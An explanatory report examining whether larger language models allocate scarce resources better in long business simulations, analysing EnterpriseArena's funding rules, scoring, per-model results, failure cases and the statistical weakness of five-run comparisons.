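# Whether larger language models allocate scarce resources better over long tasks

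## What multi-step allocation is and what "scale" means

A language model agent is a large language model that a surrounding program runs in a loop. In each cycle, the program shows the model a description of the situation, the model replies with text that names a tool and its inputs, and the program runs the tool and shows the model the result. A tool is an ordinary piece of software that, for example, returns a bank balance, places an order or applies for a loan. The model produces only text, so everything the agent can find out or change depends on its tools.

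Most early tests of agents used short tasks, such as fixing a bug in a program or completing a form on a website. *CEO-Bench* (Chen, Narasimhan and Liu, 2026) describes such tasks as typically having a clear goal, brief action and quick feedback. Its own test has the agent run a simulated software start-up for 500 days. Several research groups have built similar simulations, and some report that larger models do no better than smaller ones. To judge that claim, we need to know what these simulations demand of an agent and what "larger" means.

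### Agents, harnesses and horizons

The program around the model is called the harness. It supplies the prompts, the tools and any memory carried between steps, and its rules differ a good deal between simulations. *Can LLM Agents Be CFOs?* (Han, Qian and colleagues, 2026) describes EnterpriseArena, in which the agent runs the finances of a lending company. The harness wipes the conversation every simulated month, shows the agent its five most recent notes and allows at most 20 tool calls before the month's single action. In Chen and colleagues' simulated start-up, the agent has 34 tools and can write and run its own code for as many turns as it likes each simulated week.

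The harness matters most for memory. *FM-Bench* (Wang, Gao and colleagues, 2026) has an agent manage a football club and opens a fresh conversation at every decision. The agent can look up past facts, but its plans and reasons carry over only if it writes them in a notebook. Wang and colleagues chose this design because a harness that summarised or trimmed the history for the agent would itself affect the scores. Every score in this field similarly depends on both the model and the harness.

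The horizon of a task is the number of steps, or the stretch of simulated time, over which decisions have consequences. These two measures can differ widely. The football club simulation covers 20 years but pauses for only about 340 to 400 decisions. *OutfitterBench* (Huang, Hong and colleagues, 2026) simulates a camping-equipment rental shop for 200 days, with a round of decisions every day. The football simulation covers far more time, but it has only about twice as many decision points.

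### The parts of an allocation problem

Multi-step resource allocation means committing a limited stock of money, time or effort over many steps, where each commitment limits later choices. Huang and colleagues give the example of a rental manager with one tent free today. Renting it out earns money now but may leave it unavailable for a more valuable trip later, and the manager doesn't know whether that trip will come. If the manager has already accepted a booking for next week, even a short rental before then is risky, because the tent must be returned and cleaned in time.

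The scarce resource can be something other than cash. In the rental shop, the total purchase cost of all equipment owned or on order cannot exceed a fixed ceiling, and revenue does not raise it. A shop at the ceiling must sell equipment before it can buy more, and the dealer pays at most 55% of the purchase price. In EnterpriseArena, months are scarce because an agent that uses a month to close the books cannot raise money that month.

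A commitment limits later choices when reversing it carries a penalty. The rental shop can cancel a booking, but the compensation it owes grows as the pickup date approaches. If the shop waits to decide, it has better information but fewer options for acting on it.

The effects of an agent's decisions arrive late. In the start-up, customers pay on billing cycles, research takes days or weeks, and neglected customers don't leave immediately. In EnterpriseArena, funding arrives one to six months after the agent requests it, so an agent that waits until its account is nearly empty may run out of money before the funding arrives.

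The agent also works with incomplete information. Chen and colleagues hide customers' satisfaction and the highest price each would pay, so the agent has to infer both from cancellations, support records and simulated social media. In the football simulation, every scout has a permanent bias, so further reports from the same scout converge on a wrong figure. The agent therefore has to allow for errors that more data may not remove.

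Finally, the task has an end date, which changes what is worth buying. A youth academy that takes four years to pay for itself is worth buying in year two but not in year nineteen. Huang and colleagues score an agent on its cash plus the resale value of its equipment, minus outstanding liabilities, so it gains nothing by taking on obligations that it leaves unpaid at the end.

### A firm that fails in month six

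An invented firm shows how these parts combine. It starts with 100,000 dollars, pays 10,000 a month in rent and wages, and has one crew that can take one job a month. Each job requires 10,000 in materials, paid for immediately. A small job brings in 22,000 the next month, a profit of 12,000 before rent and wages. A large job brings in 40,000, a profit of 30,000, but the customer pays six months later. The firm fails if its cash falls below zero. The table gives its cash at the end of each month, in thousands of dollars.

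| Plan | Month 1 | Month 2 | Month 3 | Month 4 | Month 5 | Month 6 | Month 7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Large job every month | 80 | 60 | 40 | 20 | 0 | −20 (bankrupt) | – |
| Small job every month | 80 | 82 | 84 | 86 | 88 | 90 | 92 |
| Large jobs for three months, then small | 80 | 60 | 40 | 20 | 22 | 24 | 66 |

A manager who compares the two jobs on offer each month always picks the large one, which does earn more profit. The firm runs out of money in month six, one month before the first payment of 40,000 arrives, while customers owe it 200,000 for five completed jobs. No choice can save it by then, because rent and wages are still due. The last decision that could have saved it came in month five, when it still had 20,000.

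Taking some large jobs can leave the firm with more cash. If it takes three and then switches to small ones, it holds 150,000 by month nine, compared with 96,000 if it takes only small ones. It could take a fourth large job, but its cash would fall to zero in month five, and a single customer paying a month late would ruin it. How much cash to keep in reserve depends on how likely customers are to pay late, which the manager may not be able to estimate well.

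When every figure is known in advance, as in the table, a spreadsheet can solve the firm's problem as a one-off optimisation by listing the possible plans, discarding those in which cash ever falls below zero, and keeping the most profitable. In the simulations, the agent cannot do this because it does not know the future payoffs. It needs a policy, a rule for choosing the next action based on everything seen so far. The aim is to maximise the firm's expected value at the final step T, subject to cash staying at or above zero at every step from 1 to T. This constraint makes early errors especially damaging, because a run that ends in month six earns nothing from the good months that would have followed.

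Answering questions about finance also differs from multi-step allocation. Han and colleagues point out that existing tests of financial research end in an answer or a recommendation, which commits no resources. A model may be asked to explain why a firm with slow-paying customers needs a reserve, but a wrong explanation doesn't make the next question harder.

The line between allocation and trading is less sharp. A trader has limited cash, so a bad purchase today leaves less for tomorrow. But StockBench, a trading test, replays real markets, and Wang and colleagues note that the agent's orders never change the prices. In their football simulation, each rejected bid raises the hidden price at which the other club would sell. EnterpriseArena is in between. Its economy follows a fixed historical path, but the firm's debts and past fundraising change its later chances.

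### Four meanings of scale

"Scale" can refer to any of four quantities. Model size is the number of parameters, the numerical values that training adjusts. Training compute is the total amount of arithmetic done in training, which is roughly proportional to model size multiplied by the amount of training text. For example, training a model with 10 billion parameters on 4 trillion tokens (word fragments) takes about as much compute as training one with 40 billion parameters on 1 trillion tokens.

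The expectation that scale helps comes from work on scaling laws, summarised in *Optimal Sparsity of Mixture-of-Experts Language Models for Reasoning Tasks* (Nakamura, Ishikawa and colleagues, 2025). Kaplan and colleagues showed in 2020 that a model's training loss, its error in predicting text, falls predictably as parameters, data and compute grow. In 2022, Hoffmann and colleagues used such curves to find the best split between parameters and data for a fixed compute budget. These laws describe how well models predict text, so they don't show whether a model with lower loss would manage a firm better.

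Run-time computation is the computation a model uses while doing the task. It can increase without a change to the parameters, through longer written reasoning, several attempts at the same answer, or a search with checks along the way. For an agent, it also includes tool calls and steps, which the harness may limit.

In the loosest usage, a "larger" model is a newer or higher-priced one. A vendor's new flagship may differ from the old one in size, training data, fine-tuning and the length of its reasoning, and outsiders seldom know which of these changed. An improvement between versions is therefore weak evidence that greater size helped.

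### Total and active parameters

*Data Scarcity and Model Sparsity* (2026) separates a model's total parameters, which it stores, from its active parameters, which it uses for a given token. Model size can refer to either count. Each layer of a language model has an attention part, which relates the tokens to one another, and a feed-forward part, which processes each token separately. In an ordinary, or dense, model, every token passes through all of these parameters. In a mixture-of-experts model, as the paper describes it, several parallel feed-forward networks, the "experts", replace the single one. A small router scores the experts for each token, only the highest-scoring few run, and the layer adds up their outputs, weighted by score.

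Mixtral 8x7B, an open model that runs two of its eight experts for each token, has 47 billion total parameters and 13 billion active ones, according to *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026). The six idle experts account for the difference of 34 billion, so each expert has about 5.7 billion parameters and the parts that all tokens share have about 1.7 billion. (The guide's own breakdown, with 5 billion shared and 5.25 billion per expert, would give 15.5 billion active parameters instead of 13 billion.) Han and colleagues list the model at 56 billion, which is eight times seven and counts the shared parts once for every expert.

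The two counts govern different costs. *Inference economics of language models* (2025) puts the arithmetic at about two operations per active parameter for each token, where

active parameters = attention + (feed-forward ÷ s) + unembedding.

Here s is the number of experts divided by the number that run, and the unembedding is the final part of the model, which turns its internal state into a choice of token. Additional experts add almost no computation, but the hardware still has to hold them in memory, as *Slicing and Dicing* (2026) notes.

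Total and active parameters may also affect different skills. Nakamura and colleagues trained families of models on the same 125 billion tokens, with 8 to 256 experts per layer and 2 to 16 of them active. As they added experts, training loss fell and scores rose on TriviaQA, a test of factual recall. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, accuracy stopped rising past a certain number of experts and sometimes fell, while models with more active parameters reached better results. Limited data is probably part of the reason, since adding parameters without adding text leaves fewer tokens per parameter, and reasoning did best at around 20. These were small models on short problems, so the finding does not apply directly to running a company, but it is a reason to doubt that total parameters are the right measure of scale for a task that needs reasoning.

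The difference between total and active parameters matters for the best-known comparison in EnterpriseArena, in which a Qwen3.5 model with 9 billion parameters did better than one with 397 billion. Alibaba's Qwen team reports that the larger model has only 17 billion active parameters. In each of its expert layers, a router picks 10 of 512 experts for each token, and one more expert always runs. The smaller model has ordinary feed-forward layers, according to Qwen, so all of its 9 billion parameters are active. The larger model is thus about 44 times the size of the smaller by total parameters but less than twice its size by active ones. The result should be much less surprising to someone who expects good allocation to depend on computation per token than to someone who expects it to depend on stored knowledge.

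For most closed models, which outsiders can use only through the vendor's service, neither count is public. Han and colleagues list "N/A" for Gemini-3.1-Pro, Claude-Haiku-4.5 and GPT-5.4. Price is a poor substitute because it reflects hardware, memory and the vendor's margin as well as active parameters. Outsiders can therefore show that results across closed models vary with price or release date, but not that they vary with size.

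### Why the answer matters

The larger Qwen model does better on many shorter tasks. Qwen reports that it scores 83.6 on LiveCodeBench, a programming test, against 65.6 for the smaller model, and 34.3 against 18.0 on DeepPlanning, a planning test. If allocation over long tasks follows the same pattern, it should improve as models grow, and developers who want better managers can largely wait for the next model. If it doesn't, something else has to change, perhaps the training, the harness or the way developers specify the goal. Which of these to change depends on why the agents allocate badly. The models may lack an ability the task needs, in which case they would allocate badly even when trying to reach the assigned goal. Or they may have a stable tendency to pursue something else, even when doing so lowers their score.

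## The EnterpriseArena experiment

EnterpriseArena is the plainest source for the claim that larger models allocate resources no better than smaller ones. Han and colleagues published the first version in March 2026, with 11 models and two finance professionals. A later revision had 23 models and four agent frameworks, which are different ways of building the harness. Both versions conclude that larger models do not reliably outperform smaller ones. The rules, formulas and individual results below come from the first version.

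### The firm and its monthly routine

The agent is chief financial officer of a consumer lender that starts with $15 million in cash, no debt, 10.5 million shares priced at $10 each, and 5,000 borrowers with an average loan of $10,000. Its loans total about $50 million, more than three times its cash. A lender pays out each loan at once and collects repayment in instalments, so fast growth uses up cash even when the loans are profitable.

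A full run lasts 132 simulated months, or 11 years. The agent has tools that show the bank balance, the company's financial documents and market data such as bond yields, and one that forecasts cash flow from assumptions the agent supplies. It can make up to 20 tool calls a month, not counting those that save or search notes. The agent ends each month by closing the books, requesting funds or passing. Closing the books reconciles the accounts, which keeps the agent's information about the company's finances up to date. The prompt gives solvency as the primary objective and lets the agent decide what to look up and when to act.

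The wider economy follows the same path in every run, based on anonymised real monthly data on interest rates, unemployment and share prices from January 2015 to December 2025. The simulator adds random noise to the company's profit margins and customer growth each month, and the share of due payments the company collects fluctuates around 97%. Two runs with identical decisions can therefore end differently, so a single run is weak evidence about a model.

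### What happens to a funding request

The company can raise equity, by selling new shares, or debt, by borrowing. In both cases the simulator multiplies a number for market conditions by a number for the company's own standing, and the product is the chance that the request succeeds. For equity,

chance of success = market rate × 0.75ⁿ,

where n is the number of equity rounds that have already succeeded. The market rate depends on the VIX, an index of how much investors expect share prices to swing. Each success cuts the chance of the next one by a quarter, because investors become more reluctant as a company keeps issuing shares. For debt,

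chance of success = market rate × max(0, 1 − 1.5 × max(0, L − 0.5)),

where the market rate now depends on credit conditions and L is the company's debt divided by its equity. A company with $50 million of equity and $20 million of debt has an L of 0.4 and suffers no penalty. If it borrows another $20 million, L rises to 0.8 and the chance of a further loan falls by 45%. At an L of about 1.17 the chance reaches zero. Debt also becomes more expensive above an L of 0.5, and at 0.8 the company pays 1.5 percentage points more in interest.

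A successful request brings in between 70% and 100% of the amount requested, with every value in that range equally likely. Each delay from one to six months is equally likely, and the agent doesn't learn whether a request succeeded until the delay is over.

Suppose the agent asks for $20 million of equity after two earlier rounds have succeeded, and assume a market rate of 0.6. The chance of success is 0.6 × 0.75² = 0.3375, or about 34%. A successful request brings in 85% of the requested amount on average, so the expected yield is 0.3375 × 0.85 × $20 million, or about $5.7 million. In practice, the company gets between $14 million and $20 million about a third of the time and nothing otherwise. The next table repeats the calculation for other numbers of earlier rounds.

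| Earlier successful rounds | Chance of success | Expected yield of a $20 million request |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 60% | $10.2 million |
| 1 | 45% | $7.7 million |
| 2 | 34% | $5.7 million |
| 3 | 25% | $4.3 million |
| 4 | 19% | $3.2 million |

Failed requests do not lower the chance that later ones succeed, since n counts only successes. With two earlier successes and an unchanged market, an agent that makes requests in three separate months has a 71% chance of at least one success. But each request uses up a month's action, and the answer may take half a year. To be reasonably sure of having money by a given month, an agent has to start making requests most of a year earlier.

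Neither formula includes the amount requested, so a request for $60 million is as likely to succeed as one for $20 million. Successful equity rounds are the scarce resource because each one makes the next less likely, so an agent that uses them to raise small sums gives up money it could have had.

### How the score works

If cash falls below zero in any month, the run ends with a score of 0. If the company reaches the end,

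score = 5 × revenue over the last twelve months + final cash − $5,000 × tool calls.

The multiple of five reflects typical valuations of financial technology companies. Han and colleagues set the charge for tool calls after consulting enterprise experts. The charge is small compared with the cost of bankruptcy. An agent that checked its bank balance once a month for the whole run would pay $660,000, and one that used all 20 calls every month would pay $13.2 million, still less than the starting cash.

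Unlike the score in the camping-equipment shop, the formula doesn't deduct debts outstanding at the end. It also doesn't deduct anything for the share of the company that the agent has sold. Money that the agent raises and leaves in the bank therefore adds to the score, less any interest paid.

Cash makes up most of the scores in practice. The two human experts had an average score of $152.2 million and finished with $136.7 million in cash, so revenue contributed only about $15.6 million, which implies about $3 million a year. They had raised $207.1 million. A high score therefore mainly reflects raising a lot of money at good times and not running out, much more than growing the lending business.

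### Results for eleven models and two experts

The table gives averages over each model's runs, including the failed ones. The size groups are those of the first version.

| Agent | Size group | Runs surviving | Months lasted | Score ($ million) | Capital raised ($ million) | Months passed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two human experts | – | 100% | 131 | 152.2 | 207.1 | 2.3% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | Small, open | 80% | 117 | 78.8 | 92.4 | 58.4% |
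| GLM-5 | Large, open | 20% | 69 | 29.2 | 73.0 | 82.4% |
| Gemini-3.1-Pro | Closed | 50% | 96 | 26.1 | 61.9 | 82.9% |
| Claude-Haiku-4.5 | Closed | 20% | 63 | 20.0 | 31.3 | 69.5% |
| Llama-3-8B | Small, open | 20% | 68 | 16.1 | 26.7 | 60.9% |
| Qwen3.5-397B | Large, open | 20% | 69 | 16.0 | 25.9 | 94.8% |
| Mistral-Small-24B | Medium, open | 0% | 50 | 0.0 | 9.1 | 76.1% |
| Mixtral-8x7B | Medium, open | 0% | 50 | 0.0 | 11.4 | 88.9% |
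| GPT-5.4 | Closed | 0% | 43 | 0.0 | 1.7 | 99.1% |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | Large, open | 0% | 43 | 0.0 | 5.5 | 83.4% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | Large, open | 0% | 38 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 92.5% |

Han and colleagues report that 16% of runs in this version survived, a figure that seems to leave out Gemini-3.1-Pro. The results for ten of the models are consistent with five runs each, and eight of those 50 runs survived, exactly 16%. Gemini-3.1-Pro's 50% survival rate cannot come from five runs, and the spread of its scores is consistent with two runs, one that failed and one that scored about $52 million.

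The smaller Qwen model scored 4.9 times as much as the larger one, mostly because it survived in four runs out of five and the larger survived in one. Failed runs score zero, so dividing a model's average score by its survival rate gives the average of its surviving runs, which is about $98 million for the 9-billion-parameter model and $80 million for the 397-billion one. GLM-5, a large open model, also had one surviving run, which scored about $146 million, close to the experts' average. The next section considers whether a difference of three runs can support a general claim about size.

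Capital raised separates the models more clearly than model size does. The six models with at least one surviving run raised more than $25 million on average, while the other five raised less than $12 million. Part of this gap arises because a company that lasts longer has more months to raise money. Still, a company with no outside money seldom lasts long. Llama-3.3-70B requested no funds in any run and lasted 38 months on average. It is the closest available model to a do-nothing baseline, because the published results include no scripted rule for comparison, such as one that passes every month. GPT-5.4 and DeepSeek-V3.1 outlasted it by only five months.

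A passive agent looks safe at first. Llama-3.3-70B raised no funds, but its cash still peaked at an average of $38.8 million, well over twice the starting amount. Most failures came between months 40 and 60, when conditions turned from favourable to adverse. If month 0 is January 2015, these months run from May 2018 to January 2020, so most failures happened before the pandemic reached the simulated economy.

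### How the experts did better

One expert had more than eight years' experience in enterprise finance and the other more than 14. They worked independently through a screen interface, with the same tools and actions as the agents. They made about 0.2 tool calls a month, compared with 2.2 for Qwen3.5-9B, but closed the books in 94.3% of months. Closing the books carries no penalty in the score formula, and a company needs to raise funds in only a few of the 132 months. In the other months, the alternative to closing is to pass, which achieves nothing. Qwen3.5-397B passed in 94.8% of months and never closed the books.

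The experts built up cash in the first 20 months, while markets were favourable, and held more than $150 million at the peak. Even at their lowest point they had $14.3 million on average, nearly as much as they started with. Three quarters of their funding requests succeeded, compared with 24% for Qwen3.5-9B.

The number of successful requests, however, was similar, as the published shares of months imply about three for each expert and about four per run for Qwen3.5-9B. The experts raised roughly $69 million per success and the model about $24 million. Since the amount requested doesn't affect the chance of success, the model could have raised far more in the same number of rounds by asking for more. Its low success rate was a smaller problem, because a failed request uses up little more than one month's action.

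The two experts also seem to have followed different plans. They raised an average of $76.0 million of debt, with a standard deviation of $107.4 million, so one borrowed about $152 million and the other nothing. Both survived, which is good evidence that a competent player can get through the downturn in more than one way. Two people are too few to show how finance professionals in general would do. The comparison with the agents is also uneven, because the experts could remember earlier months while the agents had only their notes.

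### GPT-5.4 and the stale balance

Han and colleagues describe two failed runs month by month. In the first, GPT-5.4 made nine tool calls in month 0 and read the company's financial statements. It found that the business had generated $170,000 in operating cash over the previous year, while loan growth had used up $52.1 million. It identified this gap as the main danger and concluded that the company's survival depended on slower growth or new capital.

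The agent then ran the forecasting tool with the default assumptions, which included slow loan growth. The forecast showed cash rising from $15 million to $30.6 million in a year, and the agent dropped its concern. The forecast was right for a while, and cash had reached $40.3 million by month 24. The agent's mistake was to keep relying on the forecast after conditions had changed. In the 26 months after its initial review, it made only 11 tool calls, looked up nothing in 15 of those months, and passed every time.

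By month 27 the balance had fallen by about $6 million from its peak, and the agent passed without checking it. Cash dropped to $1.9 million in month 34. To be sure of having new money by then, the agent would have needed a successful request by month 28. The company recovered without the agent's help and had $15 million again by month 52, which gave the agent a second chance to raise money, but it kept passing. In the final months, it reasoned from balances that were one or two months old.

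| Month | Balance in the agent's reasoning ($ million) | Actual balance ($ million) |
|---|---|---|
| 27 | 37.4 | 34.4 |
| 54 | 14.8 | 13.9 |
| 57 | 10.7 | 6.3 |
| 58 | 6.3 | 0.55 |

In month 58 the agent wrote that cash was healthy, and a month later the company was bankrupt. A $5,000 call to the bank-balance tool would have shown the true figure. The agent also wrote that it wanted to avoid debt and the dilution from selling shares, although the score deducts nothing for either. In the same passage, it mentioned that the score rewarded revenue and cash.

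The run is typical of GPT-5.4, which passed in 99.1% of months. The model's averages imply that it made only one funding request across all five runs, and that this request brought in about $8.5 million.

### Qwen3.5-397B and the repeated forecast

The larger Qwen model failed despite doing a lot of analysis. Between month 0 and month 33 it made 100 tool calls, of which 46 looked up market data, 45 ran the cash forecast, and 9 checked the bank balance. It never opened the company's financial documents or closed the books.

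In the first 17 months, the agent mostly compared forecasts that assumed loan growth of 0.89% or 2% a month. In month 18 it settled on 3%, and it kept confirming this choice with new forecasts. Meanwhile, the loan book shrank from $29.3 million to $27.5 million within a few months. It is unclear how the agent could have carried out a growth plan. GPT-5.4 wrote in its own run that no available action controlled growth directly, so the 3% may have been only a number the agent entered in the forecasting tool.

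The fall in cash was visible to the agent from month 25, and it responded by running more forecasts, including four in month 31. It requested emergency funding in month 33, with $261,000 left. Even a successful request had only a one-in-six chance of paying out the following month, and the company went bankrupt. One of the model's other four runs survived, so its behaviour varied more than GPT-5.4's. But the aggregate figures show the same neglect of the accounts, as the model did not close the books in any run.

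Qwen3.5-9B began much as the other two did, making four tool calls in month 0 and rating the risk as low. But it then closed the books and had requested funds by month 3. In the same period that GPT-5.4 made 11 tool calls and passed every month, the small model made 47 calls, closed the books five times and submitted four funding requests. Its stated reason for the first request was that the loan portfolio was shrinking and had to grow aggressively. The reserve that got it through the downturn seems to have been raised for expansion, so its survival does not show that it predicted the downturn.

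### The revised version

The first version tested 11 models in one kind of harness, and Han and colleagues named the small range of models and harnesses as a limitation. Their revision used 23 models and four agent frameworks. In it, 15.4% of runs survived the full 132 months, which replaces the earlier 16% as the main result, so low survival is not limited to the original 11 models. Because the overall rate averages over all models and frameworks, it cannot show whether a particular framework helped a particular model.

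The revision also describes failure as a chain from observation to the timing of actions to the amount of capital raised, which fits the earlier runs. GPT-5.4 stopped checking its balance, so nothing prompted it to act. Qwen3.5-397B gathered plenty of information but requested funding too late. Qwen3.5-9B requested funding early and often but raised much smaller sums than the experts did.

### Other runs in the same simulator

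*Procedural Graphs* (Lu, Chen and colleagues, 2026), a later paper from a group at Google, used EnterpriseArena to test whether step-by-step advice helps an agent. The group gave the agent a map of the task, which lists the possible steps, the steps that can follow each one, and the conditions and pitfalls that apply. Before each decision, a separate call to the same model reads the part of the map around the agent's last step and writes a short piece of advice, which the agent can ignore. One illustrative entry links the cash forecast to a funding request, with a note to ask early because the money takes months to arrive.

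Claude Sonnet 4.6 survived in 44% of runs without the map and 58% with it, Grok 4.1 Fast in 26% and 40%, and Gemini 3.1 Pro in 6% and 34%. Gemini's 6% is far below the 50% reported in the first version of EnterpriseArena. That earlier figure is a poor guide to how often Gemini survives, because it seems to rest on two runs, whereas the newer percentages are all consistent with 50 runs per model. The setting may also have changed, since Lu and colleagues describe three scheduled crises that do not appear in the first version.

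The number of tool calls does not explain which models survived. Without the map, Claude Sonnet 4.6 made only 0.13 calls a month, even fewer than the human experts. Gemini 3.5 Flash made almost 19 a month, often repeating the same checks of cash and market data, and raised no money. According to Lu and colleagues, survival was associated with raising funds during stable months, well before cash ran short, for all four models. With the map, Gemini 3.5 Flash made about a third fewer calls and raised $9.4 million on average.

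In a further experiment, the researchers let a model write the map itself. Over ten rounds, the model compared failed runs with successful ones and proposed changes, and the program kept a change only if survival on a separate set of runs did not fall. Without a map, the agent survived in none of those runs and lasted 34.8 months on average, close to Llama-3.3-70B's 38 months. The first round added steps to check cash and forecast how long it would last before any funding decision, and survival rose to 45%. The second added a step in which the agent looked up its own notes, and survival reached 80%, with about three tool calls a month instead of 17.

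In a final set of 20 test runs, the survival rate was 85% with the finished map and 0% without it. A gap that wide is very unlikely to be due to chance. The model's parameters stayed the same throughout, so the improvement came from changing the harness alone. But if the crises fall in the same months in every run, as "scheduled" suggests, some of the map's lessons may apply only to this one economic history. Testing with the crises in other months would show how much of the improvement carries over.

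## What a finding of no benefit from scale can support

In EnterpriseArena, the 9-billion-parameter Qwen model kept its company alive in four runs out of five, and the 397-billion one did so once. Han and colleagues conclude from this and their other comparisons that larger models do not reliably outperform smaller ones. That is an accurate description of their results. To get from there to the claim that greater size does not help a model allocate resources, a reader needs four further premises:

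1. Each model had enough runs to show roughly how often it survives.
2. The models differ mainly in size.
3. Survival and the final score measure how well an agent allocates.
4. Results from this simulator hold for long allocation tasks in general.

The first version of the paper gives averages and standard deviations for every model, which is enough to check most of this. The intervals, probabilities, correlations and sample sizes below were calculated for this report from those figures and the simulator's formulas.

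### Five runs per model

A 132-month run yields only one observation of survival, whereas a mathematics test can yield hundreds of observations, one for each answer. At Qwen3.5-9B's rate of 2.2 tool calls a month, a full run takes more than 400 replies from the model, which probably explains why benchmark builders make so few runs. *YC-Bench*, in which an agent manages a simulated start-up for a year, compares 12 models with three runs each.

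Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, urged researchers to treat language model tests as experiments and to report the precision of their results. For a survival rate, the usual measure of precision is a 95% confidence interval, a range calculated by a method that captures the true rate at least 95 times in 100. The table gives exact intervals for some EnterpriseArena results. The last two rows use the later runs by Lu and colleagues, apparently 50 per model.

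| Runs survived | Observed rate | 95% interval for the true rate |
|---|---|---|
| 0 of 5 (GPT-5.4 and four others) | 0% | 0% to 52% |
| 1 of 5 (Qwen3.5-397B and three others) | 20% | 1% to 72% |
| 4 of 5 (Qwen3.5-9B) | 80% | 28% to 99% |
| 1 of 2 (Gemini-3.1-Pro, probably) | 50% | 1% to 99% |
| 3 of 50 (Gemini 3.1 Pro, later runs) | 6% | 1% to 17% |
| 22 of 50 (Claude Sonnet 4.6, later runs) | 44% | 30% to 59% |

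A model that failed five times out of five could still have a true survival rate of about one half. The intervals for the two Qwen models overlap between 28% and 72%, so both could have the same true rate. Fifty runs narrow the interval enough to clearly separate Claude Sonnet 4.6 from Gemini 3.1 Pro. Researchers can therefore use the simulator to distinguish models if they run it often enough.

Fisher's exact test can compare the two Qwen models, whose ten runs included five survivors. If the choice of model made no difference, each of the 252 ways to pick five survivors from ten runs would be equally likely. The smaller model gets at least four survivors in 26 of them, and the larger model does in another 26. Chance alone would therefore produce a split at least as uneven as the observed one in 52 of 252 cases, or about 21% of the time, which is above the usual 5% threshold for statistical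 significance.

The scores give a slightly stronger result. The published averages and spreads imply that all four surviving runs of the smaller model scored higher than the larger model's only survivor. Of the 252 ways to split the ten scores evenly between the two models, 12 (4.8%) produce a gap as wide as the real one. That is just under the conventional 5% threshold, but this pair attracted attention because its result was so striking, so it is weaker evidence than the same result from a pair chosen in advance.

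An experiment's statistical power is its chance of detecting a real difference. The next table gives the power of five runs per model, using Fisher's test on survival, and the number of runs needed for 80% power. The lower figure in the last column comes from the standard approximation, and the higher one adds a correction that brings it closer to Fisher's test.

| True survival rates | Power with five runs per model | Runs per model for 80% power |
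|---|---|---|
| 20% and 80% | 38% | 10 to 13 |
| 20% and 60% | 14% | 23 to 28 |
| 20% and 40% | 3% | 82 to 91 |

With five runs per model, a comparison would miss a doubling of the survival rate from 20% to 40% 97 times in 100. *YC-Bench* uses three runs per model, so there are only 20 ways to divide the six results between two models. Even if every run of one model beat every run of the other, a result that extreme would have a 10% chance of occurring if the models were equally good. A comparison of two models by rank therefore cannot reach the 5% significance level, however different they are.

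Among the ten models that seem to have had five runs each, Qwen3.5-9B survived in four of five and the other nine together survived in four of 45. If all ten were equally good, a given model would do that well about 0.14% of the time. Multiplying by ten, because we picked out the best of the ten, gives 1.4%. The models therefore probably differ in how often they survive, but this result doesn't show whether size accounts for the difference.

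The 26% average survival rate in the summary row of the published table is correct only if the human experts are counted as a twelfth model. The eleven language models alone average 19%, and their mean score is $16.9 million, not the $28.2 million in that row.

### Models that differ in more than size

Han and colleagues list parameter counts for eight of the eleven models. Among those eight, the Spearman rank correlation between size and survival is −0.31, on a scale from −1 (the rankings are reversed) to 1 (they are identical). The larger models in this group tended to do slightly worse, but with only eight models, the 95% interval runs from roughly −0.8 to 0.5. The data are therefore compatible with size being a serious handicap or a moderate help.

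Testing more models would narrow that interval but would not isolate the effect of size, because the models also differ in maker, generation and training. Three pairs of models share a maker, which removes one of those differences.

| Maker | Smaller model | Larger model | Runs survived | Other differences |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | Qwen3.5-9B | Qwen3.5-397B | 4 of 5, 1 of 5 | Only the larger is a mixture-of-experts model |
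| Meta | Llama-3-8B | Llama-3.3-70B | 1 of 5, 0 of 5 | The larger is a later release |
| Mistral AI | Mistral-Small-24B | Mixtral-8x7B | 0 of 5, 0 of 5 | The larger is older and a mixture-of-experts model |

The two Alibaba models differ less than twofold in active parameters, despite an apparently enormous difference in size. Which Mistral model is larger depends on whether total or active parameters are counted. Mixtral has more in total, but it uses 13 billion for each token, while Mistral-Small uses all 24 billion. The Meta pair is the cleanest comparison, since both models are dense and one is almost nine times the size of the other, but its result is uninformative because one survivor against none is no evidence of a difference.

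Comparisons across makers are harder to interpret because newer models do more with fewer parameters. Alibaba Cloud reports in its release announcement, *Qwen3.5*, that the 397-billion-parameter model matches a predecessor with more than a trillion parameters when the two are compared before their final rounds of training. Qwen also reports that Qwen3.5-9B scores 79.1 on TAU2-Bench, a test of customer-service agents, while an older Qwen model with 80 billion parameters scores 57.4. Qwen3.5-9B's newer training is at least as likely as its smaller size to explain why it outlasts Llama-3.3-70B in EnterpriseArena.

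Even two models from the same release may have been trained differently. Alibaba Cloud credits most of the improvement in Qwen3.5 over the previous series, apart from gains from the initial training on text, to reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts tasks and training strengthens whatever succeeded. The announcement describes a training system that supports all model sizes, but it does not give the amount of reinforcement learning each model received. If the small model had more practice at acting in simulated environments relative to its size, it might act more readily in EnterpriseArena for that reason alone.

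Models can also differ in how much computation they use at run time. Users can run Qwen3.5 with long written reasoning or with almost none. EnterpriseArena lists each model's maker and parameter count but not its reasoning mode, so some models may have reasoned at greater length than others.

To isolate the effect of size, researchers would need to test several models of different sizes with the same design, training text, later training and settings. EnterpriseArena compares models that people can choose between, which is useful to a buyer but doesn't separate the effect of size from the models' other differences.

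### A score that rewards asking for money

The score counts cash in full and deducts nothing for selling shares, so an agent may be able to score well by raising a lot of money and doing little else.

A rule that requests $20 million of equity every month, whatever happens, would raise about $187 million if the market rate stayed constant at 0.6. That is twice as much as Qwen3.5-9B raised and nearly as much as the experts did. The first success would take 1.7 months on average, and each later wait would be a third longer than the one before. Eleven successes would therefore take about 113 months, and each would bring in 85% of the request on average.

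Over the 11 years, the experts' company used up about $85 million, which is its starting cash plus the funds it raised, minus its final cash. If the company under this rule used up the same amount, it would end with about $117 million in cash. No model in the table has an average score above $78.8 million. The $117 million is a rough estimate, because market conditions change from month to month and the simulator may limit the size of a funding request in ways that the published formulas don't show. But it is high enough to justify running the rule, and published results for several other management simulations do include scripted policies. If a rule that ignores all information beats every model, a low score means that an agent failed to ask for money, which is a much narrower failing than poor allocation.

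The behaviour of the eleven models suggests the same conclusion. With this many models, a rank correlation has to be above about 0.6 or below about −0.6 to be statistically significant.

| Behaviour | Rank correlation with survival |
|---|---|
| Capital raised per month survived | 0.87 |
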